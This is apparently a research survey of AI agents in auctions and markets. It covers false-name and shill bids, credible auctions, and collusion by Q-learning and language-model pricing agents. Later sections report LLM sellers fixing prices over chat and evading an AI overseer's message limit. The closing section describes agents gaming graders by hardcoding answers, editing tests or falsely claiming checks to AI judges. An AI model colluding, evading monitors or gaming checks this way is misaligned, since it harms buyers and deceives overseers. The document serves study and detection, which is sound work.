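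Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's match with the one it would have received if every agent had been honest. Agents that misreported under the Boston mechanism mostly did as well or better, which suggests they misreported strategically. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, agents that misreported often did worse, even with preferences under which lying could have helped them. However, an agent may do better in this comparison only because others misreported. A cleaner test would replace one agent's reported ranking with its true one and leave the others unchanged.

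In a strategyproof mechanism, that cleaner test can never show that an agent gained from its own lie. If an agent still profits from false reports, one of the mechanism's assumptions has failed, and the monitor should look for a partner, a second identity or a stake outside the mechanism.

Distrust is the hardest cause to rule out with this evidence. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Hoshino and colleagues varied how far the agents could trust the operator. An agent that expects a dishonest operator to raise its price has good reason to bid low, and its bids may look just like those of an agent that has misunderstood the rule.

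### Small samples and invented preferences

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions per model, which is enough to show that the two models behaved differently but too few to estimate either one's error rate precisely. A model that misbid 5 percent of the time would still have about a one in five chance of making no errors in 30 auctions. The trials may also have covered very few cases, since Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 every time. Both models come from the same developer, and the researchers didn't investigate why they differed.

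Hoshino and colleagues ran 15,000 matchings under the five mechanisms, but used only two models and five sets of preferences. Running the same case 100 times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar case. They also ran GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for agents that reason for longer.

A deeper problem is that the researchers invented the agents' preferences and wrote them into the prompts. This lets them check a report against the truth, but a model told that an item is worth 90 to it doesn't want the item, and it may bid 90 by doing little more than copying the number. The agents in these experiments also kept nothing they won. A company that trained its bidding agent on real profits would put it under much more pressure to find a profitable lie, if the mechanism allowed one.

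Outside the laboratory, an agent may have to work out a value from a client's budget, goals and notes. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* points out that such tasks have no known right answer to compare a bid with. The value may also shift with the wording of the instructions, and Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful auctions fail for agents whose values shift in this way.

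*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records an agent's belief before the agent sees the payment rule, then compares that belief with what the agent reports under different rules. If the gap between belief and report changes with the rule, the agent is responding to the rule, whether or not its belief was correct. The agent may still have misunderstood the rule, so the other tests remain necessary.

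An operator can build a baseline for its own market by running the same model and prompt with values it has chosen itself, and has to repeat this whenever the model or the wording changes. If Albayaydh and Zhao had been running a real market, switching from one Llama model to the other would have changed the winning bids from almost never exact to always exact without changing the record of who won.

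## False identities and operators who break their own rules

Even in a strategyproof auction, a bidder may gain by bidding under several names, and a dishonest operator may gain at the expense of honest bidders.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction shows how extra names can help. It sells several items at once and lets people bid on combinations. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids, and each winner pays the loss it imposes on the others:

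payment = (the highest total the others' bids could reach without this bidder) − (the total of the others' winning bids now).

With a single item this is the second-price auction, because the only loser who would otherwise have won is the runner-up.

Suppose the items are A and B, and a rival bids 5 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Another bidder values each item at 4 and the pair at 8. If it bids honestly under one name, it wins both items and pays 5. If it enters as two bidders, one offering 4 for A and the other 4 for B, they still beat the rival together. Without the first identity, the rival would win, and the winning bids from everyone else would total 5. With the first identity, they total 4, so it pays the difference of 1. The second identity also pays 1, which brings the bidder's total payment to 2.

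| How the bidder enters | Payment per identity | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One identity, 8 for the pair | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Two identities, 4 for A and 4 for B | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 |
| Two identities, 5 for A and 5 for B | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |

A bidder who values the pair at only 4 can bid 5 for A under one name and 5 for B under another, and win both from a rival who values the pair at 5. The seller earns nothing. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, warned that false-name bids are easier to arrange online than collusion, because a bidder only needs another email address. Two strangers, one wanting A and the other B, could honestly submit the same bids and owe the same amounts, so a monitor can't detect false names from the bids alone and needs evidence about who controls each identity.

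Splitting a bid can also backfire. If the rival would pay 2.5 for either item alone, the two bids of 5 cost 2.5 each, so the bidder pays 5 for a pair it values at 4. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives a case in which even an ordinary split is a mistake. Suppose the rival bids 3 for either item but wants only one. The bidder would pay 3 for the pair under one name, but 6 under two, because each identity keeps the rival from winning an item and so pays 3.

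Whether to split therefore depends on what a bidder expects its rivals to want. For two identical items and two bidders, Gafni and colleagues proved that bidding honestly under one name is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item. With three or more bidders, no such general threshold exists. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) shows that VCG still gives the items to those who value them most if all bidders are extremely cautious, choosing between bids by their worst outcomes. But an agent trained to maximize its average profit has no reason to be that cautious.

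### When false names can't help

Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, found a condition that rules out any gain from false names in a VCG auction. Let *u*(*S*) be the highest total value that all the other bidders could get from a set of items *S*. The condition is that *u* is submodular, which means that extra items add less and less to it, or at least never add more. For a bidder who wins both A and B, it requires

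*u*(A) + *u*(B) ≥ *u*(A and B).

The left side is the least the bidder can pay under two names, and the right side is what it pays under one. In the original example, the rival values each item at 0 alone and the pair at 5, so the condition fails and the bidder profits by splitting. The condition holds for the rival who would take either item for 2.5 and for the rival who wants a single item at 3.

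The condition always holds when there is only one item, so a second bid in a second-price auction can never lower the bidder's price. It also holds for identical items if nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. But it can fail even when each rival's values are submodular. Lehmann and colleagues constructed a three-item auction with two such rivals, in which a bidder cuts its payment from 3 to 2 by splitting. An operator can rarely be sure in advance that the condition will hold, because it depends on everyone's bids.

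Changing the payment rule doesn't solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items can be both false-name-proof, meaning that bidding honestly under one name is always a best choice, and always efficient, meaning that the items go to the people who value them most. Here is the proof with example numbers.

1. Dan wants only A and Eve wants only B, and each would pay up to 8. Fay wants the pair and values it at 10. An efficient auction gives A to Dan and B to Eve. It would still do so if Dan valued A at just over 2, and it couldn't then charge him more than that. Since he could always claim that lower value, he pays about 2 at most. The same goes for Eve.
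2. Now Eve stays away and Dan values both items at 8 each. He could enter as himself and as a false Eve and pay about 4 in total. To remove that temptation, the auction must charge him no more than about 4 under his own name.
3. Finally, suppose Dan values the items at only 4 each. Fay should get the pair, because 10 is more than 8. But if Dan claims to value them at 8 each, he wins both for about 4 and gains about 4. He has a reason to lie, so the auction isn't false-name-proof after all.

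Making an auction false-name-proof can greatly reduce its efficiency. Gafni and colleagues cite an earlier result that, under mild conditions, such an auction of *m* items achieves at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible welfare in the worst case. This limit is two thirds with two items and one fifth with nine.

A mechanism that resists collusion may still be vulnerable to bidders who use false names. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets a fixed price and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group of bidders can do better by lying about what the item is worth to them, but one person can improve their chance of winning by entering the draw under many names.

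### What an identity costs

Standard auction theory in effect assumes that a second identity is infinitely expensive, while most work on false names assumes that it is free. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study the cases in between. In their example, all identities share a reward of 10 equally, each identity costs 0.1, and the other participants hold three in total. A newcomer nets 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one identity and 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two. The best number is 14, which nets about 6.8. One identity becomes the best choice only if each costs at least 1.5, or 15 percent of the reward.

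To deter false identities, each one must therefore cost at least as much as its owner can gain from it. In the VCG example, a second identity that bids 4 saves its owner 3, so it has to cost at least 3. If the owner can reuse it in a thousand similar auctions, it has to cost a thousand times as much.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider shrinking the total reward as more participants appear. If identities are free to create, each share must at least halve whenever another identity joins, so that someone who adds a second identity earns no more from two shares than they did from one. If a lone participant would receive 10, four honest participants would receive at most 5 in total, and ten would receive at most about 0.2.

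AI agents make extra identities even easier to maintain, because software can run accounts that a person would otherwise have to run by hand. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that operators can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that proofs of personhood, which rely on biometrics or social ties, don't carry over to agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Running many agents makes a count of agents a poor guide to the number of independent participants, though it isn't cheating in itself.

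Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured the problem in ERC-8004, a protocol that gives AI agents public identities on blockchains and records reviews of them. By May 2026 it had 173,473 registrations on three blockchains. One top rating, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to lift the median agent's average score to 90 out of 100. The protocol forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by reviewing them from a new wallet.

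Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as false identities because their wallets had received their first money from a common source. On the Base blockchain, removing the flagged reviews left 87 percent of rated agents with no reviews. But a common source doesn't prove a common owner. One account on Base received 6,975 agent identities at registration and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

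### Shill bids and credible mechanisms

Sellers also use false names. A shill bid is one that the seller, or someone working for the seller, places to push up the price. In a second-price auction with bids of 10 and 7, a shill bid of 9 raises the price from 7 to 9. This is safe for a seller who has seen the other bids, but a seller who hasn't seen them risks outbidding everyone. If the real bids had been 8 and 7, the shill bid would have won, and the seller would have lost a sale at 7. A blind shill bid of 9 is no better for the seller than an announced minimum price of 9.

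*Shill-Proof Auctions* cites an estimate that nearly 10 percent of bidders on eBay Motors are shills. An operator can also overcharge without inventing a bidder. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who had a trusting customer and charged the customer's full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

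An operator who always charges winners almost their full bids is effectively running a first-price auction, in which honest bidding is a mistake. If bidders expect this, they no longer have a reason to bid honestly, and the second-price auction loses its main advantage. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that even the suspicion of rigging may keep bidders away or change their bids.

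Akbarpour and Li's idea of a credible mechanism addresses the operator's incentives. In their model, the operator deals with each bidder privately. It can break the rules undetected if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules. For example, a winner who bid $100 and has to pay $99 can't rule out that somebody else bid $99. A mechanism is credible if no undetectable departure from the rules earns the operator more, on average, than following them.

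| Auction | Sealed bids in one round | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions about bidders' values, no revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays can be all of sealed-bid, strategy-proof (bidders do best by bidding truthfully) and credible (the operator can't profit by cheating undetected). A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid, which the operator can't misreport to them. An ascending auction stops when one bidder remains, so the operator never learns how much more that bidder would have paid, and a fake bid might drive them away.

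That protection depends on the operator not knowing the bidders' values. According to *Shill-Proof Auctions*, a seller who knows them can profitably use shill bids to push the price in an ascending auction to just below the highest value. A company that ran both the auction and the bidding agents, and could read the agents' instructions, would be in that position. The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, resists even this seller, because any shill bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the item. But it isn't strategyproof, since bidders have to guess how long to wait.

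First-price auctions have weaknesses too. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a winner who values an item at 10 and bids 7 would still rather pay 8 than lose it, so an operator can demand more than the bid and expect the winner to agree. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when the seller privately knows her own costs, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is not credible, while an ascending auction can be.

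### Weighing the remedies

**Identity checks** deal with false names most directly. If the operator knows that two VCG bidders have the same owner, it can combine their bids and charge 5 instead of 2. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legally verified person or company, with cryptographic proof that the check took place. This makes identities harder to get and gives a victim someone to pursue. But one person may own several companies, and a bidder may recruit friends or, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns, take over other people's agents. Those agents would pass the check because their identities are real. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per owner or source of funds instead of per address, which would help against new wallets but not against recruits.

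**Deposits** make false identities expensive only if their owners could lose the money. Otherwise they lose only the interest, which on $100 at 5 percent a year is about a cent a day. Deposits are more useful against operators, as *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) shows. In its second-price auction, each bidder first sends a commitment, a coded bid that nobody else can read and the bidder can't later change. The operator forwards all the commitments to everyone, and then the bidders reveal their bids.

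Commitments alone don't stop the operator from cheating. It can submit fake bids of 9 and 11, then wait for the real bids to be revealed. If they are 10 and 7, it reveals the 9 and pretends that whoever bid 11 has disappeared, so the winner pays 9 instead of 7. Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy is to require a deposit with every commitment and give the winner the deposit for any unrevealed bid. With a deposit of 3, the operator gains 2 from the fake 9 but loses 3 on the hidden 11.

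A large enough deposit removes the temptation to cheat if very high values are sufficiently rare, but for some distributions of values no deposit is large enough. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) handles those cases by adding rounds that require increasingly large deposits. In both designs, an honest bidder whose connection fails before the reveal also loses its deposit.

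**Public commitments** let bidders check the operator's work. If everyone announced their bids openly at the same moment, the operator couldn't misreport them. But bidders often have reasons to keep their bids secret. Rothkopf's contractor, for example, would have weakened its bargaining position with unions and banks by revealing its low costs. Publishing only the final price is not enough, because each loser can suppose that someone else made the second-highest bid. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* shows that even with public announcements, the seller in a first-price auction may gain by secretly offering one bidder different terms.

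Cryptographic proofs can replace a trusted go-between. The poet Goethe once left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked a publisher to make an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how an operator can commit to a hidden set of rules, prove that participants do best by being honest under them, and later prove that the outcome followed from them, all without revealing the rules. The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the operator and bidders to solve, and it allows a tiny chance of failure.

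Such a proof shows that the operator applied the rules correctly to the bids it received, but not that the bids came from real, separate bidders. If the seller enters a shill bid of 9 against real bids of 10 and 7, the proof will correctly confirm that the winner owes 9.

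## Collusion between AI agents

Collusion is coordination by a group of participants, called a coalition, that benefits them at the expense of the mechanism's purpose. It differs from the use of false names, where one participant acts as several. Strategyproofness does not prevent collusion.

In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the first bidder wins and pays 7 if everyone bids honestly. If the second bidder stays out, the first pays only 4, which saves 3 for the two of them to share. If they split the saving equally, the winner gains 4.5 instead of 3, and its partner, who would have lost anyway, gains 1.5. If the third bidder joins too, the winner pays nothing and the ring has 7 to share.

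The theorem covers only a bidder acting alone, so this collusion doesn't contradict it. The second bidder gets 0 from the auction whether it bids 7 or stays out, so the side payment makes staying out the better choice.

The second-price rule also discourages members of the ring from cheating. In a first-price auction where the three have agreed to bid 2, 1 and 1, the bidder who values the item at 7 could secretly bid 2.50, win, and gain 4.50. In the second-price ring, the winner still bids 10, so a partner who broke the deal to win would have to pay 10 for an item it values at 7. The ring's weak point is dividing the money. The winner may refuse to pay afterwards, and the partner may claim that it valued the item at 9, which would make it appear that its staying out saved the winner 5.

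A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport in a way that leaves every member better off, whatever the others report. A stricter version also rules out joint lies that help some members and hurt none. Without side payments, the second-price auction satisfies the weaker version because only one member can win the item and the rest gain nothing. It fails the stricter version because the second-highest bidder can reduce the winner's price by bidding less, without being worse off. If members can pay each other, the auction fails both versions.

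Some mechanisms resist coalitions that can pay their members. If a shop sells unlimited copies of a program at a fixed price of 5, nobody's report changes what anyone else gets or pays, so a coalition has nothing to gain. But the seller has to choose that price without the information that an auction is meant to get from bids.

### Agreements, learned coordination and shared models

AI agents can end up with the same high prices in different ways.

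In an explicit agreement, the participants exchange promises. People may make the agreement themselves and use software only to carry it out. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the US case against Topkins, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to make their pricing software apply them. Agents can also make the agreement. In a simulated market described in the forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, language models instructed only to maximize profit used an optional chat channel to fix prices. One seller proposed to another that they all ask 63 in the next round.

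In learned coordination, which economists call tacit collusion, the agents exchange no messages. Each agent sets its prices based on what the others charged before, and they settle on high prices through experience. Competition law generally permits this, according to *Learning to Charge More*, and the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have involved agreements.

Agents may also charge similar prices because they share a model. Suppose two sellers get their prices from the same model, and it outputs 12 for each when competition would have led to 10. Neither seller is reacting to the other. If the developer later retrains the model on the sellers' results, a price of 12 will look successful because both sellers charged it, and the retraining may push the model further toward high prices.

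Buyers pay 12 in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. An authority can punish an agreement, but correcting a shared leaning may require changing the model. Forcing one seller's price down and watching the other can distinguish learned coordination from a shared leaning. A seller that has learned to coordinate should respond, while one only following the model's general advice should stay at 12.

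Researchers define collusion differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level, though it distinguishes high prices from collusion in the strict sense. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. Much of the debate over the experiments below is about whether they meet Harrington's definition.

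### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on learned coordination. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in every period both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If each firm maximized its profit for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

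A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged last period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. The program mostly picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. After each period it updates the entry it used:

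new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values later profits. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Nothing in the program refers to collusion, yet across a wide range of settings the firms earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing firms. In the main experiment, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

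Calvano and colleagues use the strict definition of collusion, so they tested whether the programs punished price cuts. They forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both return to their learned strategies. For example, a rival charging 1.78 typically dropped its price to about 1.54 in response. In most cases, prices returned to their starting level after five to seven periods. The program that cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, made only small extra profits.

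The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to converge, or about 97 years if prices change every hour.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Prices could be high because each program would lose by cutting its price, or because each would gain by cutting but never learned this. Calvano and colleagues raised this problem about earlier work by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which even programs without memory kept prices up.

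Later studies gave the second explanation more support. *Learning to Charge More* describes work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could hold prices near the monopoly level, but prices were competitive when the programs also worked out what they would have earned at other prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion.

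The most direct test is a replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, stopped the learning and examined the finished tables. Prices were again high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A forced one-period cut was again unprofitable, in 92 percent of pairs. But other results fit badly with punishment:

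- When they forced one program to *raise* its price, the rival usually cut its own, much as it did after a price cut. (Other researchers had found this earlier.)
- In 89 percent of pairs, the two tables led back to the same long-run prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.
- When a program faced a scripted rival that would cooperate until undercut and then punish forever, 77 percent of programs undercut it within four periods.
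- A program that knew its partner's table could have planned a series of prices that raised its profit by 17.5 percent on average.

The last result is the most damaging, because punishment is supposed to make undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that the trained programs left very little room for exploitation, and put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this calculation covered only a single price change, after which the program returned to its usual strategy. The possible gain fell to 10.4 percent in five pairs that they trained until behavior was stable, as in the original study. Their calculation also assumes that the partner never learns from being exploited.

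The two teams also interpret the same result differently. In 92 percent of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, prices returned from every starting point, which they took to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also noted that after a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which would be unlikely if prices were just drifting back to a stable level. The replication does not refute that observation, but a program that responds to a rival's price increase by cutting its own price is hardly protecting high prices.

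Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate runs, and 80 percent of the price effect disappeared, which suggests that the programs had not learned strategies that work with new partners. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse, but when they let learning continue, the new pairs' prices partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A new competitor may therefore lower prices, but perhaps only temporarily.

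Other algorithms may fit the strict definition better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or less than six years of hourly changes. In 36 percent of simulations, the programs' punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, such a cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The test covered only one-period cuts, so a longer plan might have been more profitable.

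*Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can keep prices high without punishment, and notes that a test for punishment would miss them. It also cites evidence from gas stations, where pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had just been better at judging demand, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors.

Real firms may not use Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is widespread in pricing. The experiments show that high prices can arise without anyone intending them, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

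### Learning to bid low

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learning programs bid against each other in repeated auctions. The programs settled on low bids in first-price auctions with no extra feedback, but not in second-price auctions.

This is the reverse of what the bidding ring would suggest, since a ring is safer from cheating under the second-price rule. The results differ because a ring has a chosen winner who bids high, while these programs drift toward the same low bid. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10, both bid 2, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each expects to gain 4. In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids any higher wins for certain at a price of 2 and gains 8. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so only bids between 2 and 6 raise its expected gain. A program that tries bids at random will therefore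 find more bids that improve on the shared low bid under the second-price rule. Banchio and Skrzypacz also considered other explanations, including that Q-learning is better at finding a strategy that is best whatever the rival does.

The operator only had to reveal the winning bid afterwards to make the first-price auctions competitive, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). A program can then work out what other bids would have earned. The same kind of information also made the pricing programs in Asker's study competitive.

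### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained when they enter a market, so they don't need the long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market. The agents were given past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't message each other and weren't told that their rival was a computer. Each run lasted 300 periods, which would be less than two weeks if prices changed hourly.

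The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first repeated that goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily choose that wording without thinking of collusion.

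To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. They then reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised prices by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A planted sentence about undercutting lowered prices by the same amount. Worry about price wars therefore affects prices, though modestly.

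It is less clear whether the agents punish each other for cutting prices. With the first set of instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the next period. When one agent had the first set and the other had the second, the agent with the second set charged less and earned more. The agents may have overestimated how much their rivals would retaliate.

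Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 agents in first-price auctions where bidders learned what bid would have won, feedback that leads Q-learning programs to bid competitively. The agents still bid well below the item's value to them when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value. The average profit was 0.6 percent when the instructions instead stressed that higher bids win more often.

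Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but profits rose only 43 percent of the way. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), three leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept prices above the competitive level in markets with three sellers. Nearly all the open-source models in the same test priced below that level.

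### A market where sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave AI sellers a way to make explicit agreements. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. The price in these experiments was halfway between the two. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had costs of $80 per lot. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. All the agents in the main experiments ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

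The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send the others one message per round, and ten without messages. They also tested two outside influences on sellers who could talk. An AI overseer read the messages and, if it saw strong collusion, limited all later messages to five characters. Separately, a note from the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission any seller without healthy margins.

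The last column below is a rough estimate from the other two, since each trade earns a seller the price minus $80.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | About 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | About 43 |
| Messages, overseer | $86.24 | $365 | About 58 |
| Messages, profit pressure | $96.26 | $378 | About 23 |
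| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | About 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is midway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price in that range would let everyone trade, so an average of $90.52 is not evidence of collusion on its own. Comparing the conditions is more useful.

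The effect of messages on the average price is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at $88.06 to $92.87 with messages and $86.18 to $89.69 without. The other evidence of coordination is stronger. Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, their asks moved closer together, and a second model that read their private reasoning, but not their messages, found more signs of coordination. In one message, a seller urged the others to hold firm on high asks and not undercut each other too quickly.

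Yet the sellers who could talk earned less on average, $451 against $613, though these intervals overlap too. They held out for high prices while the buyers, also AI agents, refused to pay them, and many trades never happened. If all 150 trades had gone through at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500. They did better toward the end of the sessions, so a longer market might have given a different result.

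A definition of collusion that requires the group's profits to rise would exclude the sellers who agreed to keep prices up, because they would probably have earned more without the agreement. But buyers still lost trades, and the same sellers might succeed in a market with more desperate buyers. A monitor that looked only for unusual profits would have missed them. It is better to treat coordination against the mechanism's purpose as attempted collusion, and to measure separately whether it raised prices and whether it increased the group's profits.

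The overseer had a clearer effect on prices, which fell to $86.24. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the five-character limit took effect, with messages such as "wait" or a single arrow. Others became cautious earlier. One planned a message to gauge the other sellers' mood "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the average price rose to about $96, and the overseer made almost no difference to it. The increase may not mean more collusion, since a seller acting alone would also ask for more after such a threat. The chief executive's note also used a bad metric, the average price on completed trades. The sellers achieved a high average by making few trades, and their total profit fell from $451 to $378.

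GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and ten sessions per condition is a small sample. But later models have used communication in the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which models colluded through other channels when they had access to them.

### Mixing models and changing instructions

There is only weak evidence that high prices come mainly from sellers sharing a model. If they did, mixing models should lower prices. In a further experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 with a mixture. The mixed group made the highest total profit, $638, although the differences are within the margin of error. Sellers running on Claude were more willing to compromise with buyers, so which models are in the market may matter more than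 whether they match.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion and that pairs running the same model do not collude more strongly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a large model with a small one can even help collusion, because the large one sets a high price and the small one follows. Agents therefore don't need to share a model to keep prices high, though these results don't rule out that models from different developers have learned similar habits from similar training text.

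Instructions have a larger effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two GPT-5-mini sellers that gave weight to future profits raised prices by 57 percent, compared with 22 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, turned the increase into a decrease. But instructions can also increase collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) searched automatically for better instructions, and the agents reached stable high prices without any explicit agreement. The resulting strategies also worked in markets that the search had not covered. A company that tunes its pricing agent's instructions for profit could therefore end up with a colluding agent without asking for one.

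## How graders, validators and AI judges are exploited

An agent rewarded for passing a check can cheat without a colluding partner, because it only has to get past the checker.

Suppose an agent earns a fee if its program for sorting names passes ten tests. It could collect the fee in several ways without writing a sorting program.

An agent asked to write a sorting program could produce the expected answers without sorting anything. If the agent can find out which ten lists the tests use, it can write a program that stores the sorted version of each and returns the matching one. The program passes the tests but fails on other lists.

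An agent could interfere with the check, for instance by changing the tests so that they accept anything. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench are vulnerable to this because they run tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls.

An agent could copy someone else's work. A copied sorting program still sorts, so no test of its output will expose the copying. Whether anyone loses depends on what the payment was for. A customer who only needed a working program loses nothing, but an examiner who wanted to know whether the agent can program learns nothing from the copy. A network that paid ten agents for independent solutions also loses if they all submit the same one.

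Finally, the agent could persuade the judge. Tests can't grade an essay or a repair plan, so the operator may have a person or a language model judge the work. The agent can then add text to sway the judge, such as a confident account of checks it never ran.

### What CAISI found in its transcripts

Evaluations of AI models are a good place to look for these patterns, because evaluators keep transcripts of what the agents did. CAISI, the US government's testing center, searched transcripts that it had originally collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how:

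1. Three language models read each transcript, along with the task's score, its intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count.
2. Each reviewer reported any cheating it saw, pointed to the relevant messages and gave its confidence from 1 to 10.
3. CAISI kept the detections with an average confidence of at least 5.
4. People checked every case in which cheating had led to a pass.

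CAISI chose to start with overzealous reviewers because it could remove false alarms later but might never find the cases reviewers missed. Hamin and Edelman report the resulting rates, which are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by hacking a practice system | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
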